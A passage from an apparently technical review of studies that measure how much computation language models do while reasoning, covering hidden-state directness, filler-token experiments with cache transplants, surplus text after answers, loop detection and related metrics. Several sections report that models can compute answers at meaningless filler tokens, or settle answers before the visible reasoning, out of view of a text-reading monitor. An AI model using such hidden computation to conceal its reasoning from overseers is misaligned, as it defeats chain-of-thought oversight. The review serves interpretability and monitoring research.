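They then compared six reasoning models with versions of the same families that had no reasoning training. Each model made five attempts at each problem, and the researchers recorded hidden states at five layers after every tenth token. Their main measure is directness, the distance between the first and last recorded states divided by the length of the path between them:

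$$D=\frac{\lVert h_T-h_0\rVert_2}{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t-h_{t-1}\rVert_2}$$

When the updates are of equal length, this is the same ratio as Aligned Change, except that the path joins individual states rather than averages of 500. Longer paths are usually less direct for purely mechanical reasons. Gjølbye and colleagues note that biologists who track animals know this well.

To correct for length, they fitted a straight line for each model and layer that predicts directness from $\log N$, where $N$ is now the number of tokens. They then subtracted the predicted directness of each trace from its actual directness to get a residual. For example, if the line predicts 0.05 and the actual value is 0.06, the residual is +0.01. Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between these residuals and difficulty.

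On programming problems, the median correlation between difficulty and directness in reasoning models was −0.73 before the correction, so harder problems appeared to produce less direct paths. After the correction, the correlation was +0.41, meaning that paths on harder problems were more direct for their length. The table gives the medians after correction.

| Problems | Reasoning models | Models without reasoning training | Reasoning models, correct traces | Reasoning models, incorrect traces |
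|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | +0.41 | −0.04 | +0.40 | +0.10 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Logic puzzles | +0.26 | +0.24 | +0.51 | +0.31 |

Gjølbye and colleagues describe a reversal in all three domains. In mathematics I would call it a disappearance. For example, the figure for one of the DeepSeek models went from −0.54 to −0.03. The reversal is clear in the logic puzzles, but it is just as strong in models without reasoning training.

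Correcting for length also weakened the correlations between difficulty and other properties of the path. On harder programming problems, the hidden states of reasoning models seemed to spread over more dimensions. The number of directions needed to capture 90% of their variation had a correlation of +0.65 with difficulty, which fell to +0.18 after correction. The correlation for a second estimate of dimension went from −0.41 to +0.03. Even after correction, the path bent more evenly on harder programming problems in reasoning models, with a correlation of −0.52 between difficulty and unevenness. Difficulty made almost no difference to this in the other models.

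Correcting for length with a straight line can itself create false patterns. For random walks of 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 tokens, directness halves each time the length quadruples, say from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25, while $\log N$ rises in equal steps. The best straight line through these points leaves residuals of +0.04, −0.08 and +0.04, so the longest trace looks more direct than the middle one after correction, although the traces differ only in length.

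Gjølbye and colleagues therefore tried three other corrections. One uses $N^{-1/2}$ in place of $\log N$, which would remove the false pattern in this example. The models' order was almost the same as with $\log N$, with a rank correlation of 0.96. But the correlation with the $\log N$ order fell to −0.003 when they used logarithms on both sides, and to −0.62 when they compared only traces of similar length. They report that reasoning models still differed from the others on programming under all four corrections. However, which reasoning models show the strongest effect depends heavily on the correction.

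They consider uneven bending the more stable measure because the order of the models changes less, but the size of the effect still varies. The medians for reasoning models on programming were −0.50, −0.46, −0.25 and −0.02 under the four methods, apparently in the order above. If that order is right, the effect almost disappears when the traces have similar lengths, which is the comparison that assumes least about how length affects the measure.

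### Why programming stands out

Gjølbye and colleagues suggest that hard programming problems more visibly make a model choose a strategy, revise it and check the result. Three small language models labelled each sentence of the traces, and the corrected effect was strongest where the text contained more changes of strategy and more expressions of doubt. In the four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, changes of strategy statistically accounted for 71% to 145% of the link between difficulty and directness. A share can exceed 100% when the rest of the link has the opposite sign. In QwQ-32B and Phi-4-Reasoning, the share was about 30%, with wide uncertainty. The labels and the hidden states come from the same text, so the labels can't show what causes the effect.

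A difference in directness might also follow from a difference in ability. Reasoning training made a much bigger difference to these models' programming ability than to their mathematical ability. On the Rasch scale, QwQ-32B scored 0.82 in programming and its counterpart scored −1.89, while in mathematics they scored 1.87 and 2.04. In all four Qwen pairs, the reasoning model was no better than its counterpart at the mathematics problems. The logic puzzles count against ability as a full explanation, because the reasoning models were also better at those but did not stand out in directness.

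The analysis also used the whole reasoning trace for reasoning models but only the text before the first block of code for the others. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, that was typically the first 38% of the output. Moving the cut-off barely affected the reasoning models' correlations but changed the other models' correlations by 0.09 on average and by up to 0.22.

The effect also appears early, both in the trace and in the network. On programming problems it was already present in the first 10% of the trace and hardly changed after that. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the corrected correlation was 0.45 after the first layer, 0.48 in the middle and 0.47 at the last layer. After one layer, a hidden state still depends mostly on which token the model has read. If the effect came from computation deep in the network, it should be weaker after the first layer. A simpler explanation is that models use different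 words when they write about harder problems, and the path reflects those words.

Gjølbye and colleagues looked for a cause inside the model and did not find one. A linear formula could predict difficulty from the hidden states, so they removed that information from the recorded states and recalculated directness. The corrected correlation went from 0.4829 to 0.4828. Pushing the hidden states along the formula's direction during generation had no more effect than pushing them in a random direction.

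### Total and average movement

The opposite signs in the two studies of correctness don't necessarily conflict. Cumulative Change is a total and StALT is an average, so a long incorrect trace can have a higher Cumulative Change than a short correct one but a lower StALT. Models often keep writing after reaching an answer, which adds to the total regardless of its effect on the average.

At the ratios in *U-Space*, a correct trace of median length would need an average movement 1.33 to 4.79 times as large as that of an incorrect trace of median length to match its total movement. *U-Space* also directly demonstrates the effect of averaging or adding across tokens. It lengthens the reasoning without adding information that should change the model's certainty, and keeps the question and answer fixed. As the text grew, some uncertainty scores rose and others fell because they combined the tokens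 in different ways.

Because StALT is an average, it has a further advantage over the Latent-Trajectory signals. The average step in a random walk is the same after 5 steps as after 17, so the calculation that produces all three of Vilas and colleagues' results has no equivalent for StALT. Length could still affect StALT through the text, for instance if long traces repeat themselves more, but in the one case Furuya and Tanimura checked, StALT also predicted correctness among traces of similar length.

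Averaging over segments also removes most of the movement from token to token. If hidden states scatter independently around a fixed point, averaging 500 of them makes the distance between neighbouring averages about $\sqrt{500}\approx 22$ times smaller than the distance between neighbouring hidden states. A trace could have large token-to-token jumps and little slow change, or the reverse, so dividing Cumulative Change by the number of updates would not necessarily reproduce StALT's result.

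Gjølbye and colleagues' directness contains an average as well. If $m$ is the average distance between neighbouring recorded states, the path has length $Tm$, so

$$D=\frac{\lVert h_T-h_0\rVert_2}{T\,m}$$

For traces of equal length, higher directness means either that the two end states are further apart or that the average step is smaller. The more direct paths on hard programming problems could therefore have smaller steps. That would fit Furuya and Tanimura's finding that failed traces had smaller average movement, because models fail more often on hard problems. Gjølbye and colleagues do not report $m$, so this is a guess.

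This guess is easy to test because about 3 terabytes of traces and hidden states have been published. One could take correct and incorrect attempts at the same problem, match them for length and compare $m$. If the correct attempts still had larger steps, neither length nor difficulty could explain the difference, and the next explanation to rule out would be wording.

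## Filler tokens and text written after the answer is settled

Most of the evidence so far relates temporal change to whether the final answer is correct, which reveals little about where in a trace the useful computation happened. Filler tokens and text written after the answer is settled allow a more direct check. When a model answers after a row of meaningless tokens such as dots, researchers can test whether the answer depends on the hidden states at the dots. A reasoning model may also keep writing after it has settled on an answer. A good measure of useful computation would be high at the dots that affect the answer and low in the surplus text.

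### Dots before the answer

A dot carries no information about the problem, but the model still computes a vector for it at every layer. *Think before you speak* (2023) adds $M$ dummy tokens, so the model computes $M$ more vectors per layer before it answers. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced the written reasoning of commercial models with dots and found no benefit. In 2024, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that small transformers can learn to use dots, but only after training on worked solutions whose steps can run in parallel.

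The restriction to parallel steps follows from the architecture. When a model writes "85", the result re-enters at the first layer, so every layer can build on it. If the model writes a dot instead, later positions can use the 85 only through keys and values at or above the layer where it formed. Adding dots therefore makes room for more parallel calculations, but a chain of dependent steps still can't be longer than the number of layers allows.

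The hidden work can be easy to read in a model trained this way. *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, a blog post, examined a four-layer model with 34 million parameters, trained to find three numbers that add up to zero. The model's top prediction at the filler positions was always another dot, but the original written steps appeared among the lower-ranked tokens. Replacing each dot with the second-ranked token did not change the results.

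Larger models benefit from filler tokens without special training. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that adding 300 counting tokens ("1 2 3" and so on) raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that chain three facts. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) then tested 13 models that had to answer at once, with or without the numbers 1 to 100 before the answer. Adding the numbers raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.8% to 57.0% on nested arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication.

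The benefit is limited to some models and tasks. In the same tests, GLM-5 did not improve significantly, and counting did not help Qwen3-235B, although other fillers did on some tasks. *Think Fast* (2026) pooled results from many benchmarks and found that filler had almost no effect, whereas repeating the question moderately helped GPT-5.4 and the Opus models.

A gain in accuracy also doesn't prove that the model worked on the problem at the filler positions. Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler in Qwen3-235B from attending to any earlier text, including the question. The gain on multiplication remained when the prompt had no worked examples, so the filler positions could not have held any calculation about those particular numbers. The researchers suggest that the filler may have changed how the model spread its attention or used position. To show that the model does useful computation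 at the filler positions, an experimenter has to change the representations there and see whether the answer changes.

### Swapping answers through the dots

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, did this with two very large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They used four tasks with intermediate values that are easy to name, and put dots, counting or the alphabet between the question and the answer. They gave Kimi K2 an easier version of the equations. The table shows accuracy without and with filler.

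| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Two facts added | Atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| A letter of a recalled name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Linked equations | A variable defined through another variable | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

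Filler placed before the question gave no benefit, as expected if the model uses filler positions to work on the question. Scrambled sequences helped less than ordered ones.

The main test was a cache transplant, a form of activation patching. For example, one problem adds 93 to Mozart's age at death (35), and another adds 93 to Elizabeth I's (69). The experimenter runs both, then replaces the keys and values at the dots of the Mozart problem with those from the Elizabeth problem. The question is still about Mozart. If the dots hold nothing specific to the problem, the answer should remain 128, but if the model relies on a fact stored there, the answer should shift towards 162.

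Across 500 such pairs with 100 dots, the donor problem's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th place among the possible next tokens, and in 13% of pairs the model gave the donor's answer. Transplants between sets of equations, where the model has to compute the intermediate value rather than recall it, changed the answer in 35% of pairs and produced the donor's answer in 6%. Most of these changes therefore disrupted the original answer without producing the donor's. The dots affect the answer, but the model doesn't rely on them alone.

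Brauer and colleagues also ran the test on subsets of the filler positions. For sums of two facts with 50 dots, they used the logit lens and found the first number readable at 12 of the 53 positions (the filler region is slightly longer than the row of dots). Transplanting only those 12 produced 93% of the shift in rank from transplanting all 53. Transplanting the other 41 had a much smaller effect and never swapped the answer.

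They could also read the hidden values without knowing what to look for. Their method applies the logit lens at every filler position in the upper half of the network, subtracts what is common to all problems, and gives the 50 strongest tokens to another language model to interpret. With the better of two interpreters, it recovered the intermediate values in 82% to 94% of correctly answered problems, depending on the model and task. Without an interpreter, the values were among the top two tokens in 35% to 85%. The interpreter's higher scores depend partly on context from other tokens in the list. For DeepSeek V3's two-fact sums, its score fell from 82% to 36% when the list contained only numbers, without fragments of element names.

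On two-fact sums, both numbers were among DeepSeek V3's top two tokens in 55% of wrong answers and 34% of correct ones. The sum was in the top two in only 2% of wrong answers, compared with 22% of correct ones. The two facts are more readable in the failures probably because no sum competes with them for a place in the top two. The model had found both facts but failed to add them, so a wrong answer can follow a good deal of useful computation.

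### What temporal change would be at a dot

Dots allow an unusually clean measurement of temporal change because successive dots are the same token. Subtracting one dot's representation from the next cancels the token's embedding and the layers' average response to it. The remaining change depends on the context, which includes the problem but also the dot's position in the row. For instance, a model given several examples with exactly 50 dots may well encode how many remain.

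No published study appears to have measured temporal change at filler positions. Existing results suggest that it would not be zero. In two-fact sums, the first number is most readable early in the filler and the second is most readable later, so the hidden states must differ. But there are several reasons to expect the change to be small compared with that in ordinary text.

The prediction at nearly every dot is another dot, so the vectors near the output should be similar. In the Qwen3 models, StALT appears to follow a single layer at each token, and it would be low if that layer is the last one. The useful differences may also be in much earlier layers. Baherwani and colleagues compared two fillers in Qwen3-235B, one that helped a lot and one that helped little, and copied hidden states from the better filler into a run with the worse one. Copying at layers 0 to 30 of 94 recovered over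 90% of the difference in accuracy, while copying at layer 70 or above lowered accuracy.

Different dots may also perform much the same calculation. If they do so in the same layers, the writes can be large and still cancel in the difference between neighboring dots. In the linked equations, Brauer and colleagues found the intermediate values in the same order of depth as without filler, but spread over many positions. Temporal change can also be small when a result stays available over a stretch of dots. Suppose the 12 positions that hold the first number came in one unbroken run with identical hidden states. Temporal change would be zero at 11 of them and large only where the run begins and ends.

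Counting would probably produce the opposite error. The tokens in "1 2 3" have different embeddings and lead to different predictions, so temporal change should be larger than for dots. Yet dots and counting improved DeepSeek V3's accuracy on the one-fact task by about the same amount, so the measure would show a difference in computation where there is little difference in benefit. The two fillers don't help every model equally. When Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, wrote its own filler, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% without filler to 39.2% with dots and 45.8% with counting.

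An experiment using mostly existing methods could settle whether temporal change measures the computation done over filler tokens. It would run DeepSeek V3 on two-fact sums with 50 dots, and on control questions of the same length that simply state the answer. At every layer, it would take the difference between the hidden states of successive dots, subtract the average difference at the same place in the control runs, and measure the length of the result. If temporal change does measure the computation, this length should be larger for the sums than for held-out control questions and, within the sums, larger at the positions where transplants change the answer than at the others. The share of these influential positions that fall below the typical value for the rest would directly estimate how much computation the measure misses.

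Brauer and colleagues have already recorded hidden states at every layer and filler position, so half of this experiment requires only calculations on existing data. Furuya and Tanimura score only generated tokens, which usually excludes filler because researchers insert it themselves. Filler that Kimi K2.5 writes itself can be scored.

### Reasoning past the conclusion

In *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how representations move during surplus text. They collected 4,780 reasoning traces with correct answers to mathematics problems. Another language model, Qwen3.5-27B, edited the traces by deletion only, marking the sentences at the end of each trace that came after the conclusion and were not needed for the answer.

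He and colleagues then had an evaluator model read each trace and recorded its hidden state at the end of every sentence. Here $h_t$ is the state after sentence $t$, and $T$ is the last sentence. Hidden displacement is the L2 distance from one sentence end to the next. Forward progress is the part of that movement that points towards the final state, and curvature is the cosine distance between two successive movements:

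$$D_t=\lVert h_t-h_{t-1}\rVert_2\qquad G_t=\frac{(h_t-h_{t-1})\cdot(h_T-h_{t-1})}{\lVert h_T-h_{t-1}\rVert_2}$$

$$C_t=1-\frac{(h_{t-1}-h_{t-2})\cdot(h_t-h_{t-1})}{\lVert h_{t-1}-h_{t-2}\rVert_2\,\lVert h_t-h_{t-1}\rVert_2}$$

For each trace, they compared the average over the removed sentences with the average over the ones the editor kept.

| Measure | Kept text | Removed text | Removed text lower | Removed text higher |
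|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 44.92 | 21.91 | 79% of traces | 16% |
| Displacement per token | 2.83 | 1.65 | 79% | 16% |
| Forward progress | 20.50 | 10.79 | 79% | 17% |
| Curvature | 1.17 | 1.09 | 73% | 27% |

Representations usually changed less per token in text written after the answer was settled than in the text that led to the answer, as expected if representational change tracks useful computation. But the change per token in the later text was still 58% as large, and in about one trace in six it was larger.

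He et al. also conclude that the removed text makes weaker progress towards the end state. This seems to be almost entirely because it moves less. Dividing average forward progress by average displacement gives 0.46 for the kept text and 0.49 for the removed text, so both made about the same progress per unit of distance moved. Their efficiency score is 0.19 for kept text and 0.09 for removed text, but it averages over sentences, so a sentence that hardly moved counts as much as one that moved a long way.

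In both groups, the hidden state hardly changed across many sentences, and the paper doesn't explain why. If the evaluator processed text only up to a maximum length, for example, every sentence beyond the limit would show no change. Most of those would be removed sentences, because the removed text always comes last. Even without such a limit, a hidden state might change less from sentence to sentence late in a long text. The removed sentences need to be compared with sentences that the editor kept and that come equally late in other traces.

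There is better evidence that the editor removed text of little value. He and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on the traces from one of their two source models. Training on the edited versions raised its average score on three mathematics tests from 41.1% to 49.8%. Cutting off random endings of similar length lowered the score to 29.0%, so shorter traces alone don't explain the gain. But this shows which text is good to train on. A model that checks its answer and finds it correct has done real computation, even though the editor may well delete the check.

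The hidden states also come from the evaluator, not the model that wrote the trace. The evaluator only read the surplus text, so its hidden states reflect what that text contains and can't reveal any extra work the original model did while writing it.

### When the answer becomes fixed

An editor judges from the text when the reasoning is complete, but the answer may be settled inside the model much earlier. Researchers test for this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from hidden states.

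*Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares three ways to predict the final answer from part of a trace: a probe, cutting the trace off and forcing the model to answer, and a monitor that reads only the text. On MMLU, the probe and forced answers were accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor could identify the answer only later. On harder questions, the probe and the monitor improved together as the trace went on. The written reasoning therefore seems to help the model reach its answer on hard questions but to contribute little on easy ones.

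Other studies detect a model's decision before it writes any reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a probe can read the final answer before the reasoning begins. Pushing the hidden states along the probe's direction changed the model's answer, so that direction helps determine the answer. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports the same for the decision to call an external tool. Pushing the hidden states reversed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark, and the reasoning that followed often justified the reversed decision.

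Models sometimes decide late in the trace. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that can act or abstain, probed the trace a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through and at the end, and found that the decision formed late. It warns that a probe at the end may only be reading what the model has just written, which makes results from early probes more convincing than results from late ones.

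None of these studies reports temporal change, but they suggest a possible problem for StALT. In Qwen3, StALT is higher for correct answers, which tend to come from easier problems. If easy mathematics problems are like easy MMLU questions, their answers are also settled earliest, and StALT would be highest in the traces where the written text matters least to the answer. Easy mathematics may be different, because even a simple sum can require written steps that a knowledge question does not. One could test this by marking the point in each trace where forced answers stop changing and comparing temporal change before and after it, using the same pairs of successive tokens on both sides.

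### Repetition loops

Reasoning models sometimes get stuck repeating the same passage. In an exact loop of several different tokens, the hidden states keep moving. Suppose they cycle through (0,0), (3,0) and (0,4). The successive distances are 3, 5 and 4 in every round, so average temporal change is 4 after one round and still 4 after a hundred, although everything after the first round is repetition. The distance should shrink towards zero only when the model repeats a single token.

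A loop shows up in the pattern of the distances and not in their average. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRE*, use this to stop a model early. They take the last layer's hidden state at the end of each reasoning step, compute the L2 distance and cosine similarity between successive steps, and combine them:

$$z_t=\lVert h_{t+1}-h_t\rVert_2\,\bigl(1-\cos(h_t,h_{t+1})\bigr)$$

Their program then compares the last 32 values of $z$ with the same series shifted by one to eight steps. If the correlation is at least 0.7 and the best shift stays the same for eight steps in a row, the program classifies the model as looping and makes it answer.

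In an example from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the values rose and fell regularly around steps 184 to 187, where the model kept repeating a binomial expansion. They changed sharply at step 17, where the model wrote "Alternatively" and tried a new approach. Li and colleagues say that regular fluctuations reliably signal loops, but they support this with plots of selected traces and do not report how often the program missed a loop or stopped useful work. Useful work could produce the same pattern, for example when a model checks eight cases in turn and writes an equation and then a comment for each.

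Stopping early shortened the output by 14% to 36% across three model sizes and three sets of mathematics problems. Accuracy rose in seven of the nine combinations, stayed the same in one and fell in one, with an average gain of about 2.4 points. The largest gain, from 60% to 70%, is three problems out of 30. The settings also seem to have been chosen on one of the reported benchmarks. The results suggest that the rule often stops models without hurting accuracy. A program that looks for repeated phrases in the text might do as well, but the experiments did not include one.

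### How often the measure would be wrong

There is no estimate of how often representational change misses computation that did occur. The transplants identify filler positions that affect the answer, but nobody has reported how far the hidden states move there. The best available figure for the opposite error, indicating computation where there was none, is that in 16% of traces the hidden states moved further during text written after the answer was settled than during the reasoning before it.

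That figure probably understates the problem in practice. It comes from comparing averages over two long passages after an editor has found the boundary between them. Guessing that the later passage is surplus would be right every time, because the editor deletes only endings. Without the boundary, one has to judge single sentences or tokens, and the two groups of sentences overlap so much on these measures that He and colleagues advise against using them to decide which sentences to delete. They also measured movement from the end of one sentence to the end of the next, so the error rate for movement between tokens could be higher or lower.

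## Other measures of how much a model computes

Several other measures are more selective than temporal change. For example, they may count only changes to the model's prediction, or only changes that were hard to foresee. Their inventors mostly tested them as Furuya and Tanimura tested StALT, by checking whether they predict whether the model answers correctly, so difficulty and trace length can distort these results too.

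### Predictions that settle late

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, assume that a token takes more thought if the model keeps revising its prediction until the late layers. They apply the logit lens after every layer and compare each prediction with the final one. Their distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$D_{t,l}=H\left(\frac{p_{t,L}+p_{t,l}}{2}\right)-\frac{H(p_{t,L})+H(p_{t,l})}{2}$$

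where $p_{t,l}$ is the prediction at layer $l$, $L$ is the last layer and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. In bits, the distance runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no token in common.

A prediction settles at the first layer where the distance is at most 0.5. Chen and colleagues call a token a deep-thinking token if its prediction settles in roughly the last sixth of the network (layers 31 to 36 in gpt-oss-120b). The deep-thinking ratio is the share of such tokens in a trace.

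In one response from gpt-oss-120b, words such as "and" settled early, while tokens after "+" or "=" settled late. The answer, "13", settled late the first time and earlier when the model repeated it. A measure of new information should behave like this, because repeating a result takes less work than finding it. However, this is a single example.

In their main test, Chen and colleagues generated 25 answers per question with eight model settings on four benchmarks. They sorted the answers into five groups by deep-thinking ratio and correlated the ratio with accuracy across the groups. The correlation averaged 0.687 over the 32 combinations of setting and benchmark, compared with 0.605 for self-certainty, a measure of confidence, and 0.594 for shortness (negated token count).

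A correlation computed from five group averages can be high even when the effect is small. If accuracy rose from 60% to 64% in one-point steps across five evenly spaced groups, the correlation would be 1. The deep-thinking ratio's lead over shortness also depends on one setting, gpt-oss-120b at low reasoning effort, the only one where longer answers were ever more accurate. Without that setting's four results, the average correlation is 0.75 for shortness and 0.68 for the deep-thinking ratio.

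Choosing between answers to the same question provides better evidence. Chen and colleagues generated 48 answers to each question, kept the half with the highest deep-thinking ratio and took a majority vote. With gpt-oss-120b at medium effort, this gave 94.7% accuracy on AIME 2025, compared with 92.7% for a vote over all 48 and 87.3% for a vote over the shortest half. In two models and on all four benchmarks, selecting by the ratio did at least as well as selecting the shortest answers, so the ratio seems to add something that length and difficulty can't explain. A vote over a random half would have been a useful control.

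Oddly, though, the selection used only the first 50 tokens of each answer, which worked slightly better than using the first 100 to 2,000. A model often uses its first 50 tokens to restate the problem, so the ratio may reflect how a good answer begins more than how much computation it involves.

The ratio is also an average, so it has the same drawback as StALT. In one pair of answers to a geometry problem, the wrong answer had 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9%, and the correct one had 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0%. The wrong answer therefore had about 3,850 deep-thinking tokens, more than five times as many as the correct one. Raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b made it more accurate but lowered its ratio, much as thinking mode lowered StALT on GPQA-Diamond. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model spreads its computation over more tokens at higher effort, and they advise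 against comparing ratios between models or modes.

Settling depth is also an imperfect measure of depth. A prediction that comes close to the final one at layer 10, moves away and returns at layer 35 counts as settled at layer 10. Some tokens may also appear to settle late only because the plain logit lens decodes the middle layers poorly. With Lombardo and colleagues' corrected lens, many final predictions appeared in much earlier layers than with the plain lens.

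Csordás and colleagues measured depth by skipping layers and averaging the layer numbers, weighted by how much skipping each layer affected the processing of later tokens. This average did not increase with the difficulty of a mathematics problem or with the number of facts that had to be chained together to answer a question. Models therefore don't seem to make more use of deep layers on harder problems to compute results that later tokens need, although individual hard tokens might still settle late.

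Chen and colleagues also tried a version that replaces predictions with hidden states and measures the cosine distance between each layer's hidden state and the final layer's. For gpt-oss-120b at medium effort, the correlation with accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.63 on AIME 2025 and from 0.90 to 0.17 on HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition. This suggests that changes in the prediction are more informative than changes in the representation, but the comparison may be unfair because they apparently kept the threshold of 0.5, which means something different for cosine distance than for a distance between predictions. Both versions compare layers at a single token, so neither measures change from one token to the next.

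### The length of the hidden state

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Norm*, propose an even simpler measure, the length of the hidden state. They justify it with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$h\approx\sum_i z_i d_i$$

Each direction $d_i$ is a feature, and its activation $z_i$ is how strongly it is present. Researchers can often match a feature to a recognisable concept. Zhang and colleagues trained an autoencoder for each layer and compared responses with and without written reasoning. They defined "reasoning features" as those whose average activation rose most with reasoning.

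If the features have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, Pythagoras' theorem gives

$$\lVert h\rVert_2^2\approx\sum_i z_i^2$$

Suppose a hidden state has length 30 when a model answers directly, and reasoning adds a perpendicular vector of length 40. The new length is 50, and we can recover the 40 from the two lengths alone, because $\sqrt{50^2-30^2}=40$. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that, up to error terms, the total increase in the reasoning features lies between two constant multiples of the square root of the increase in squared length.

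The proof assumes that reasoning adds a vector nearly perpendicular to everything else. If reasoning instead added (−30, 30) to (30, 0), the result would be (0, 30), which has the same length. Zhang and colleagues report that the assumption holds well enough in their models. But they define the reasoning component as whatever distinguishes responses with reasoning from direct ones, so a feature that responds to words such as "wait" could count as reasoning.

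Across the layers of four models, hidden-state length had a rank correlation of 0.84 to 0.88 with the activation of reasoning features. Both rise in the later layers, and hidden states usually get longer with depth anyway, so the layer number might correlate almost as well. Zhang and colleagues compared length with three kinds of entropy but did not test the layer number.

Comparisons within one layer avoid this problem. At layer 34 of Qwen3-8B, hidden-state vectors were consistently longer with thinking mode on than with it off. Suppressing the tokens with the longest vectors in the late layers also reduced performance more than suppressing random tokens. But attention sinks often have very long vectors, and damaging them can ruin any output, so a better test would exclude them.

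Zhang and colleagues used vector length to decide which layers to run again, how to adjust hidden states and which answer to choose. They report an average gain of 4.51% across benchmarks and 9.13% on challenging reasoning tasks. Vector length can therefore be useful even if it does not measure computation.

These results suggest another explanation for some of the evidence on StALT. Zhang and colleagues found that hidden-state vectors were longer with thinking mode on in Qwen3-4B, the same model in which thinking mode raised StALT on mathematics problems. Longer vectors increase L2 distances even at a fixed angle, so they could produce that rise without any larger change in direction, unless StALT mostly follows the normalised last layer.

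### Changes that are hard to predict

Temporal change is in effect the error of a very naive forecast, which expects each hidden state to be the same as the last one. Herrmann and colleagues use a learned forecast instead. They insert a layer, called a PHi layer (for "prediction of hidden states"), in the middle of the network. It works in three steps:

1. An encoder turns the hidden state $g_t$ into a probability distribution over a compressed code $z_t$.
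2. A decoder rebuilds the hidden state from a sample of the code, and the upper layers continue from the rebuilt version.
3. A component called the prior predicts the distribution of the code from earlier codes alone.

The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the encoder's distribution $q$ and the prior's distribution $p$:

$$L_{\text{PHi}}(t)=D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z_t\mid g_t)\,\Vert\,p(z_t\mid z_{<t})\big)$$

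KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between two sets of probabilities, weighted by the first set. Here it is zero when the prior predicts the encoder's distribution exactly, and larger when the current hidden state contains something the prior did not predict.

The connection with temporal change is easiest to see if both distributions are normal with the same spread $\sigma$ in every direction. The loss is then

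$$\frac{\lVert\mu_q-\mu_p\rVert_2^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $\mu_q$ is the centre of the actual code and $\mu_p$ the centre of the predicted one. If the prior always predicted the previous code, this would be the squared temporal change of the codes, apart from the scale. A better prior removes the predictable part. In a repetition loop, average temporal change need not fall, but a prior that had learned to recognise loops could bring the loss close to zero after a few rounds.

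Herrmann and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer and a small recurrent network on four tasks. In one, each text came from an unknown automaton, a simple machine that generates strings, and the network had to infer the rules from the text. The loss was significantly higher on this task than on the others, including recall of memorised sequences. The loss also predicted the number of bits needed to describe the automaton. In experiments on mathematical reasoning, it predicted how complex a problem was and whether the model's own reasoning was correct.

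What counts as new information depends on the prior. A prior that could add would predict the code for the answer to 47 + 38, so the loss would be near zero. The measure can detect this computation only because the prior can't do everything the model can. Two models with priors of different quality could therefore have different losses for the same amount of computation.

The PHi layer also requires training and changes the network that it measures. *Multiple Token Divergence* (2025) avoids this by using models that already have an additional, shallow prediction head. At each position, it measures how much the full model's prediction differs from that of the shallow head:

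$$\text{MTD}(t)=D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{full}}\,\Vert\,p_{\text{shallow}}\big)$$

Suppose the full model gives "85" a probability of 0.9 and the shallow head gives it 0.1. If we treat all other tokens as one group, the divergence is

$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.1}+0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.9}\approx 2.5\text{ bits}$$

At a comma that both predict with the same probability, it is zero.

*Multiple Token Divergence* reports that its measure separates complex tasks from simple ones better than earlier methods. On mathematics benchmarks, the measure rises with problem difficulty, and lower values are associated with more accurate reasoning. These results are consistent if harder problems require more computation and models fail at them more often.

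By contrast, StALT in the Qwen3 models and the deep-thinking ratio are higher for correct answers. If they measured effort, they would probably be higher on the hard problems that models get wrong. They may instead reflect how well a solution is going, or long failed traces may contain enough filler to lower their averages.

Multiple Token Divergence can detect computation only if it affects the next token. At a filler dot, the full model and the shallow head would probably both predict another dot, so the divergence would be close to zero even where Brauer and colleagues' cache transplants changed the answer. Hidden-state prediction could do better because it uses the hidden state itself. No published study seems to have tried it on filler tokens.

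### Getting closer to the answer

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Paths and Dense Rewards*, measure progress by how much each written token raises the probability of the correct answer $y$:

$$v(s_i)=\log p(y\mid x,s_1,\dots,s_i)-\log p(y\mid x,s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})$$

Here $x$ is the question and $s_i$ is the $i$-th token of the reasoning. If the probability of the answer goes from 0.10 to 0.05 and then to 0.80, the gains are −0.69 and +2.77. They add up to 2.08, the natural logarithm of 8, because the answer is eight times as likely as at the start.

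By this measure, reasoning would bring no gain on average if a model's current probability for the answer already took into account everything it might write before answering. The average probability after the next token would then equal the current one. Liu and colleagues show that under this kind of consistency, the average logarithmic gain is zero or negative.

A model that has to answer immediately can't use reasoning it has not yet written. So if the probability of the correct answer rises as the model writes more reasoning, averaged over many traces, the written text contributes something the model could not work out in a single step.

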